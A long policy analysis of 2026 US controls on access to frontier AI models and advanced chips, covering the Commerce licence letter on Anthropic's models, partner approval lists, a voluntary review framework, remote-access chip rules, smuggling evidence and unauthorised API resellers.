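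A Claude user sees nothing comparable to the blueprints the Canadian colleague saw, because the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers and the user receives only an answer. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this access as a release of the technology. In 2016 BIS explained that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal anything. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

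Commerce's past practice also supports this. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on to treat remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

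One argument for Commerce's position is that access arguably gives away part of the technology, because rivals can use it to distil a model. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some individual answers could be controlled technology because they contain information needed to develop controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. This is more persuasive for a working exploit than for help with a spreadsheet, but it would justify controlling only certain answers, not the two whole models that the letter covered.

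The letter has its strongest legal basis in its coverage of Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom may work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights could also deny access to the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, but Kessler's remarks to Congress in July show that BIS still considers the power available.

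### Why a nationality rule shut everyone out

Anthropic cut off Americans, although the letter didn't require it, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

An ordinary account gives the provider an email address, a means of payment and a rough location, none of which establishes the user's citizenship. An identity check may not establish it either. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for example, accepts a driver's licence, which a foreign national can hold.

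The restriction is even harder to apply to business customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that it could also cover requests from a customer's internal tools and autonomous agents. If a US bank has built Claude into software for its analysts, Anthropic receives requests from the bank's account and may not know which analyst made each one. The bank would have to look up the citizenship of every employee and contractor who uses the software, then block some of them. It could probably do this in a few weeks, but Anthropic had only a Friday evening to comply, and by its own count it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people.

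A supplier that can't tell which of its users are foreign, and that faces criminal penalties for mistakes, has little choice but to treat all of them as foreign. The rule therefore affected the Americans it was meant to exempt. Even if Anthropic could have applied it perfectly, the rule would have been crude, because nationality is a poor predictor of what someone will do with a model. For example, a Canadian hospital's security team would have lost access to Fable, while an American criminal would have kept it.

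Many of the people who lost access were defenders. Heal Security reports that over 80 people from the security industry, including leaders at companies such as Adobe and Nvidia, publicly asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

### The approved list

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the organisations named in an annex to the letter, or their foreign employees, and its own foreign staff could use the model again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies.

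The list solved the verification problem because Anthropic can tell whether an account belongs to a particular bank, but can't easily tell whether a user is Brazilian. A Brazilian analyst could now use Mythos 5 if their bank was on the list, and an American analyst also needed a listed employer. This made Commerce's policy, which had started as a rule about nationality, much closer to the developers' own access programmes.

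This also explains why Commerce restored access to Mythos first, even though Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable, the model involved in the jailbreak. Commerce could name everyone who would get Mythos, whereas Fable was meant for the public.

The list was shorter than Anthropic's own, which included about 200 organisations by early June. At the end of June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for other partners, foreign and American.

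Lutnick's letter mentioned an evaluation of diversion risks but otherwise gave little indication of how Commerce had chosen the names. Semafor had earlier reported official concern that Anthropic was supplying partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. The concern was reasonable, but an organisation left off the list couldn't tell whether that was why. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the names "at any time", so organisations on the list had no assurance of staying on it.

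On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable became publicly available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for government testing.

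With the licence requirement gone, Anthropic could now legally give Mythos 5 to anyone. But in the same announcement it said it would keep coordinating with the government on which Glasswing partners got access, so the approved list that the requirement had produced effectively stayed in place.

### GPT‑5.6 and the executive order

OpenAI faced a similar but milder restriction. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it released GPT‑5.6 only to a small group of partners. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that the US government had approved the partners and that OpenAI limited the release at the administration's request. OpenAI's own wording, quoted by Mayer Brown, was softer. It said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and, Axios reports, considered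 such reviews unsustainable. It released GPT‑5.6 to the public on 9 July.

In principle, OpenAI could refuse a request more easily than an order. But it had just seen the government force its main competitor's best models off the market, and a 13-day delay must have seemed minor by comparison. Because GPT‑5.6 was a general-purpose release, government approval determined who could use an ordinary commercial product during those 13 days.

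Both companies were dealing with an administration that had recently disclaimed any plan to license models. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, and Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints the full text. The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. It works in stages:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of classified tests of hacking skill, which models count as "covered frontier models".
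2. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though officials and journalists often describe them as a wait before public release. The text sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait considerably longer than a month. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a draft in May allowed the government 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

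The order also specifies that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later Commerce imposed a licence requirement, relying on export law. This was legally consistent with the order, which leaves agencies' existing powers alone.

### Who was choosing the customers

In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the White House was taking over decisions about who could use new models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report, according to which the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now required government approval. Quartz (2026) adds that a new programme called Gold Eagle would create a central body with the authority to decide. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

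The denial accurately describes the executive order, but it doesn't rule out what CNBC's sources described, because a developer who is free to refuse can still have strong reasons not to. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model whose developer ignores the order's path, and that the industry now knows this. Developers would already have known it from the events of June. Officials had also just approved two sets of customers by name, so CNBC's report was plausible.

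The details are less certain. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) mentions Gold Eagle only as an effort to coordinate fixes for software flaws. That resembles the vulnerability clearinghouse the executive order called for more than an office that approves customers, though one programme could do both. If the White House did take over the whole decision in July, it has since given much of it back.

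### The procedure in force now

Most organisations that want a restricted Anthropic model now deal only with Anthropic. The lower two tiers of its Cyber Verification Program include Mythos models, and the government has no stated role in approving applicants to those tiers.

The exception is Specialized Access, the top tier, where the US government takes part in every review. Anthropic doesn't name the agency involved or explain what happens if the company and the government disagree, so a rejected applicant may not know which of them objected. The closest thing to a published criterion is the August post's statement that the joint expansion of Glasswing focuses on protectors of critically important infrastructure that meet strict security requirements.

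The voluntary framework governs what happens before a release. White House staff presented it to the industry on 4 August, and Fortune (2026) reports that the companies present, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to it. The White House decided not to publish it, so outsiders couldn't learn which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

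A later agreement deals with safety inside the companies rather than with their customers. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord with the president, promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations of their models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a light-touch approach, which the president called self-policing. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December.

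The chip rule of November 2026 requires export licences for some computing power. For the models themselves, the government currently relies on cooperation, but it can use the "is informed" letter if cooperation fails.

### Security grounds and missing rules

The government's best argument is that a public rule would have taken too long to write. If a jailbreak really did give the public a tool for finding and exploiting unknown flaws, attackers could do lasting damage within days. The letter also got Anthropic to produce a fix and a set of commitments within 18 days, after the company had reportedly refused to act when officials first asked. A Commerce spokesman emphasized that speed.

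Anthropic's tests of other models on the same tasks raise doubts about whether there was an emergency. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the one exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5. If the results are right, removing Fable considerably hindered defenders but had almost no effect on attackers, who could use another model.

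Anthropic had an interest in that result. Kessler told Congress that the government makes its own assessments and pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. But Anthropic reports that researchers at the centre examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If they did, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide licence requirement.

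More charitably, officials may have worried that the jailbreak, though narrow and not very harmful, was a sign that someone would find a broad one. Anthropic expects that somebody eventually will. The concern is fair, but it applies to every developer, as Anthropic argued when it objected that such a standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

Singling out Anthropic also led to suspicion of a vendetta. The Pentagon had already declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. The restrictions on GPT‑5.6 two weeks later are some evidence against a vendetta, although the government made only a request to OpenAI but threatened Anthropic with prosecution. Nobody outside the government can determine whether it treated Anthropic unfairly, because it hasn't published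 the test it applied to either company.

Keeping the benchmarks classified is defensible, because a developer that knew exactly how they worked could train a model to score just below the threshold. But that reason doesn't justify hiding the procedure, the grounds for refusing a customer or the means of appeal. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Small companies have to guess at rules that large ones have read and can plan releases around.

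Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objects to its doing so without a process laid down in law. Rozenshtein likewise calls on Congress to set standards and a defined procedure, and Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government uses blunt tools because it has no trusted process or proportionate remedies. The four House members had asked Lutnick for details that a statute would normally provide, such as the criteria for lifting the restriction and who decides. Kessler responded to calls for more rulemaking by saying he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". He is right that a detailed statute could quickly become outdated, but Congress could set the procedure in law and let officials set and update the technical thresholds.

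The lack of a process also affects whether customers stay with the licensed supply. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, warns that overly strict controls push buyers towards other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop their own. He has seen this happen with night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption. He is just as sceptical of loose controls, because some of what the United States sells freely will end up in China and Russia.

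Foreign customers have the most reason to look elsewhere. A bank in Frankfurt could pass all of Anthropic's checks, follow every term of its licence and still suddenly lose access to the model because of a letter it isn't allowed to read. Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington, and the European Commission warned that the controls shouldn't discriminate.

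## Licensing chips and rented computing power

Export law is easier to apply to chips than to models, because a chip is an object that has to cross a border. But anyone with a login can use a chip located in another country. Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia or Singapore, and the US government appeared to allow it. Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required licences for large rentals of this kind. The US government has also licensed sales of some weaker Nvidia chips to China, while smugglers have supplied the stronger ones. The chip trade therefore gives some evidence of whether buyers give up smuggled chips when they can buy or rent legally.

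### When a data centre needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to some foreign data centres. The requirement applies if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

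A "large amount" is more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the government's measure of how much arithmetic a chip can do. To get a chip's TPP, multiply the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so:

- 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP for each chip
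- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96 chips

It therefore takes access to 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that this requires 95 standard servers of eight chips each. With Nvidia's newer chips, it takes only 334 B200s or 223 B300s.

The threshold applies to the computing power that restricted customers can use, regardless of the data centre's total capacity. A data centre in Portugal with 20,000 H100s could rent 500 to a Chinese company and the rest to European companies without triggering this requirement.

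This limit is low by the standards of the largest AI developers. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* puts the first of xAI's Colossus data centres at 220,000 or more chips of the H100's generation, about 300 times the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan that the government never enforced, would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, though it counted shipments rather than access.

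BIS counts linked data centres together because an operator could otherwise avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between buildings. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each of two sites. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they provide 12.7 million. If the operator has networked the sites to share work as a single pool, the rule treats them as one 800-chip cluster. Digital links count as well as physical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

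A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could work well for running a finished model for many users. The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there were never exported.

The license requirement also makes it harder to rent through a middleman. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that it applies even when a customer from an unrestricted country uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company, or supplies models to one. A notable exemption covers systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops. The operator can't use them to generate new content, and someone has to report the arrangement to BIS.

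### What a supplier has to find out

A server maker that receives an order from the Portuguese data centre must obtain the data centre's know-your-customer checks before shipping and be ready to show them to BIS. The checks must establish whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers, because otherwise a Chinese company could rent through a spin-off.

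If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS treats this as a red flag and presumes that the server maker knows of a prohibited use. The server maker then has to resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or give up the sale. If it ships anyway, it risks the penalties for a knowing violation. It can't rely on the data centre having an innocent reason for withholding the information, such as a confidentiality clause in its contracts.

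This is a sensible change to suppliers' incentives. Asking few questions used to make it easier for a supplier to claim ignorance, but the supplier now needs answers to make that claim. However, the answers come from the data centre, which profits from the sale and may itself have been deceived.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a supplier who needs no licence must still warn the buyer that taking on enough Chinese business later would require one. Whoever makes that change must apply for the licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase.

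Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS decides applications case by case and hasn't promised that existing services can continue.

### The five countries

A separate requirement covers advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. When it reviews an application, it considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well its officials cooperate with BIS, according to The National Law Review (2026). Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions between preapproved organisations.

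Companies with a US headquarters or parent don't need this licence in the five countries, as long as the supplier sends BIS a monthly report of what it shipped and to whom. The exemption doesn't cover the rental requirement, so an American-owned data centre in Malaysia still needs a licence to rent 758 H100s to a Chinese company.

Smugglers can get around destination-based licensing by choosing another destination. In one Taiwanese case, the accused declared that their servers were going to Japan. BIS can add countries to the list, and it threatens import restrictions and tighter licensing against governments that tolerate evasion.

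### Whether renting out a chip is an export

The rule departs from BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing power isn't an export. BIS had also supported the House's Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule.

Legal authority looks strongest just before an exporter ships a chip. Export controls have long depended on what the recipient will do with an item, and for a data centre that includes who will rent its computing power.

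Export law applies less clearly when the chips are already abroad and only the tenants using them change. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classifies the switch to a prohibited use as an "in-country transfer", which export law covers, but the data centre keeps possession of the chips throughout. A court would have to decide whether a change in who logs in counts as a transfer.

The 90-day deadline has the weakest legal basis. An operator that received its chips lawfully and keeps the same customers hasn't shipped anything or changed how the chips are used. WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition these licences would lift. This may be why BIS threatens to restrict the operator's future supplies instead of declaring the existing service illegal. The threat could work whatever the legal position, because a data centre that can't buy the next generation of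 chips will soon lose customers.

Since October 2023, BIS rules have required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now maintains that this always covered chips in other countries if a Chinese company was the main remote user, meaning that it used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, and they seem unfair to operators who relied on the agency's earlier advice.

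BIS issued the rule without consulting the public first. Agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

### The chips that China may buy

Nvidia has designed several weaker chips to comply with US limits on sales to China. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that these made up about 15% of Nvidia's sales while they were legal, most recently from about February 2024 to April 2025. The main one in that period was the H20, whose sale the US government blocked in April 2025. The government reversed the decision in July, and exporters can now apply for licences case by case.

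In January 2026 BIS opened the same kind of review to a much better chip, the H200. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) says a chip must have less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth (how quickly it moves data to and from its memory) to qualify. The H200 qualifies, with the same TPP as the H100 (15,832), but the B200 is over the limit at about 36,000.

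The January notice in the Federal Register (2026) attaches these conditions:

- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.
- An independent laboratory must test the chips before they leave the United States.

The volume cap still allows large sales. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could ship 500,000 to China. The chips must also pass through the United States so the government can collect a 25% tariff. The laboratory test confirms only that the chips are what the licence describes. After delivery, preventing diversion depends mainly on the buyer's own checks.

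Chinese purchases of Nvidia's AI chips fell in the first half of 2026 despite the new licences. A Russian-language report of figures from the research firm IDC, *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026), puts Nvidia's shipments to China at 678,000 chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier. That was 34% of the market by number of chips, compared with 28% for Huawei. The totals don't separate H200s from weaker chips, so they are a poor guide to how much computing power the licences supplied.

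One reason for the fall is that the Chinese government discourages companies from buying American chips, to get them to support domestic manufacturers. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that the government made exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and that officials often ignore grey-market and black-market imports. Most Chinese buyers of licensed chips therefore face obstacles from both the American and Chinese governments, while buyers of smuggled chips may face little trouble from either.

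### How much smugglers have supplied

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) gives the central figure as 140,000. The researchers relied partly on 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' stated stocks implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS (2025) warns that these data are patchy and probably unreliable.

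*Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) has the best estimate of how many chips were smuggled into China through the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power), with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total computing power. Court cases and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these H100-equivalents, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

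Trade records also suggest large-scale chip smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian trade figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. False export declarations would produce a gap like this, though it can also have legitimate causes, such as goods that only pass through a port.

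There is no comparable estimate for 2026. Expansión cites a figure of 276,000 smuggled chips from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, but this is an assumption, set at 4% of planned US production. The number is about double the figure for 2024, but it is probably in B300-equivalents, the unit the institute uses for planned production. By TPP, each of those is worth about 3.4 H100s, which would make the total equivalent to over 900,000 H100s.

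In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that China had more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware divides this by the chips' rated power to get roughly 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. There would be fewer chips if the 1.5 gigawatts include cooling or the rest of the servers. SemiAnalysis hasn't published a breakdown by chip or by year, so its figure doesn't show whether smuggling slowed after H200 licences became available.

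### Prosecutions and penalties

A wilful breach of US export law carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also ban the offender from exporting and impose a civil penalty of up to about $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher.

In October 2025 the Houston businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty and admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. According to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*, the scheme used false shipping records and more than $50 million wired from China.

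In a larger case, prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two other men in March 2026. Prosecutors say servers worth at least $510 million went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. The $2.5 billion figure often given in press reports is the total an intermediary company bought, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. The indictment alleges that the group showed inspectors replica servers in place of the missing ones. Liaw and the others haven't been convicted.

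Taiwanese authorities have accused nine people in a case involving 130 servers that contain B300 chips. Seventy-four of the servers reached China. The US case against the dealer Greg Lui involves another $300 million worth of servers, which allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore.

The three American cases together cover just under $1 billion of goods. Finansavisen's *Smugles for milliarder* (2025), reporting an investigation by the *Financial Times*, describes over $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips reaching China in three months of 2025. A rack typically sold for around $500,000, about 50% above the US price. The penalties are severe, but with such a large markup and a modest chance of prosecution, it isn't surprising that dealers keep taking the risk.

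### What Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that the company's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion.

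Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export law. He blamed the long supply chain and said the smuggler is likely to be a customer of a customer's customer. That is plausible, since Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, who sell to data centres or dealers.

That defence is weaker for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers.

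The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after Nvidia could not carry out some inspections. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating.

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 on its own judgement. Under the November rule, a supplier whose customer withholds information about who is using the chips can't legally ship more until it resolves the doubt or obtains a licence. The rule would have required Nvidia to investigate earlier, but it would not have affected the servers Megaspeed already had.

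Huang promised a new compliance chief, a board committee on export controls, and tracking software called Fleet Intelligence, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* (2026). Congress is considering two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would add controls on chip exports.

### Whether legal sales displaced smuggling

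Legal sales seem to have displaced a little smuggling, but most of the chips sold legally probably added to the total supply. The most direct evidence is from July 2025, when demand for the best smuggled chips fell somewhat after the government lifted the ban on the H20, according to Finansavisen. But dealers kept selling B200s and had started offering the B300, which wasn't yet widely available. The report of lower demand was an impression formed within weeks of the decision, and nobody measured the drop.

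The H20 was on legal sale for nearly all of 2024, yet smugglers brought in perhaps 140,000 better chips. They had buyers because the H20 has only about 15% of an H100's processing performance, so a company that wanted to train a leading model couldn't get the same result with the legal chip.

Rented chips are a better test, because a Chinese company could rent the same processors that smugglers were selling. Large-scale smuggling continued in 2024 and 2025 even though these rentals appeared to be legal. Some buyers evidently wanted the hardware in their own buildings, perhaps for privacy or because a foreign government could cut off a rental. Renting may still have reduced smuggling considerably, since some renters would otherwise have bought from smugglers.

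The H200 is the most important case for current policy and the one with the least evidence. Expansión reported in July 2026 that black-market prices had doubled in recent months. If licensed H200s were satisfying buyers who would otherwise have used smugglers, one would expect prices to fall. But prosecutions could have raised prices by making smuggling harder, and demand for computing power was growing quickly everywhere.

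Other changes also make a before-and-after comparison unreliable:

- China's government discouraged legal purchases just as the United States began to allow them.
- Nvidia released its Blackwell chips, including the B200 and B300, which gave buyers a new reason to smuggle.
- Investigators were looking harder, so more known cases doesn't necessarily mean more smuggling.

Smuggling appears to have grown in 2025, when the H20 was unavailable for several months. This fits the theory that buyers turn to smugglers when legal supply stops, but the arrival of Blackwell chips explains the growth at least as well.

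The evidence also mostly concerns users who had no licensed way to get the chips they sought. A Chinese company that may buy H200s is still barred from buying B200s, so if it gets B200s from a smuggler, it is getting something that no licence offers it. Tom's Hardware names Alibaba as the company that obtained the $510 million of servers in the Liaw case. China's government later allowed Alibaba to buy American chips, but the alleged diversion took place months before the United States opened H200 licensing, so it doesn't show a licensee turning away from a supply it already had.

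### The arguments over licensed sales

Supporters of licensed sales argue that China will get computing power somehow and that the United States is better off supplying it. Through licensing, BIS learns who bought the chips, and the buyer gets a supply that it could lose by breaking the terms. Licensed sales also bring in tariff revenue and keep Chinese developers using Nvidia's software, which is one reason they prefer its chips. When Nvidia's sales fell in early 2026, most of the Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks increased their shipments, so some buyers do switch to domestic suppliers.

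David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, disputes that those suppliers are a good substitute. He reports that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that Huawei will probably produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. Huawei's 28% market share counts chips rather than computing power, so it overstates how strong a competitor the company is. If Feith is right, refusing to sell H200s would hold China back, because it couldn't replace their computing capacity at home.

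Evidence also suggests that Chinese developers still want chips they can't license. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analyzed the weights of leading Chinese open models and found signs that developers had trained models including DeepSeek's V4 on Blackwell chips. The developers may have rented these chips legally abroad, so the finding doesn't prove smuggling. But it suggests that permission to buy an H200 wouldn't satisfy the most ambitious buyers.

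The case against licensed sales is stronger on current evidence, at least if the aim is to limit China's computing power. Licensed sales do provide visibility, but only into the licensed chips, and nobody has shown that selling more of them substantially reduces smuggling. The case for licensing would be stronger if the price of smuggled B200s fell after large deliveries of H200s.

The November rule could make smuggling more attractive, because it restricts the legal route that offered the best chips. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Companies that lose large rentals after 17 February could rent smaller amounts, use data centres in the United States or buy weaker chips. But those that need many Blackwell chips in one place would have few legal options, and some would probably turn to smugglers.

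## What unauthorised sellers offer: price, quality and risk

Anyone with a few dollars can buy unauthorised access to a model, whereas a rack of smuggled Nvidia servers costs about $500,000. Sellers usually run a relay, a server that passes customers' requests to Anthropic, OpenAI or another AI company through the seller's own accounts and sends back the answers. Chinese developers call these relays transfer stations.

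Some relays are legitimate. OpenRouter, for example, sells access to many developers' models through one account and discloses where it sends requests. Shadow APIs don't disclose this, so their customers can judge them only by the model name and price they list.

Most of these sellers offer ordinary commercial models. In the summer of 2026 Okta, an identity-security company, examined a service called Poison Claude, which sold Claude Opus 4.8 and three older models but none of the Mythos models that Anthropic reserves for approved users. Its customers were avoiding the official price or a regional ban. There is much less evidence about unauthorised sales of licensed capabilities, and it comes mainly from one forum seller's advertisements.

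### What buyers pay

AI developers charge programmers by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Qian (2026) reports in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that Chinese relays usually charge one yuan (about 14 US cents) for tokens that cost a dollar from Anthropic. She puts discounts at 70% to 90%. A Chinese user in the LessWrong discussion *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?* gives a similar range, based on dozens of sellers on the shopping site Taobao.

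Criminal sellers offer comparable discounts. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes Google's investigation of one such service, Jet Night. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* covers the security firm Bitsight's study of 16 underground forums from February to August 2026, which included price advertisements from a reseller called CloseRouter.

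| Seller | Product | Asking price | Official price | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese relays | Claude, by the token | About 1 yuan | $1 | 70–90% |
| Poison Claude | Claude, by the token | 5–15 cents | $1 | 85–95% |
| Jet Night | Unlimited monthly plan | About $60 | $100–250 | 40–76% |
| CloseRouter | GLM, per million input tokens | $0.053 | $1.12 | 95% |

Some listings are even cheaper. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* report, mentions discounts of up to 97% on access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. Some of those sellers promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the account. Gizmodo reports that sellers of stolen logins offer round-the-clock customer support and money-back guarantees.

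But not all unauthorised sellers offer discounts. In December 2025, three popular shadow APIs were selling OpenAI's GPT‑5 at 71%, 100% and 109% of the official price. Customers of the most expensive one presumably wanted a model they couldn't easily buy from OpenAI, or a way to pay in their own currency.

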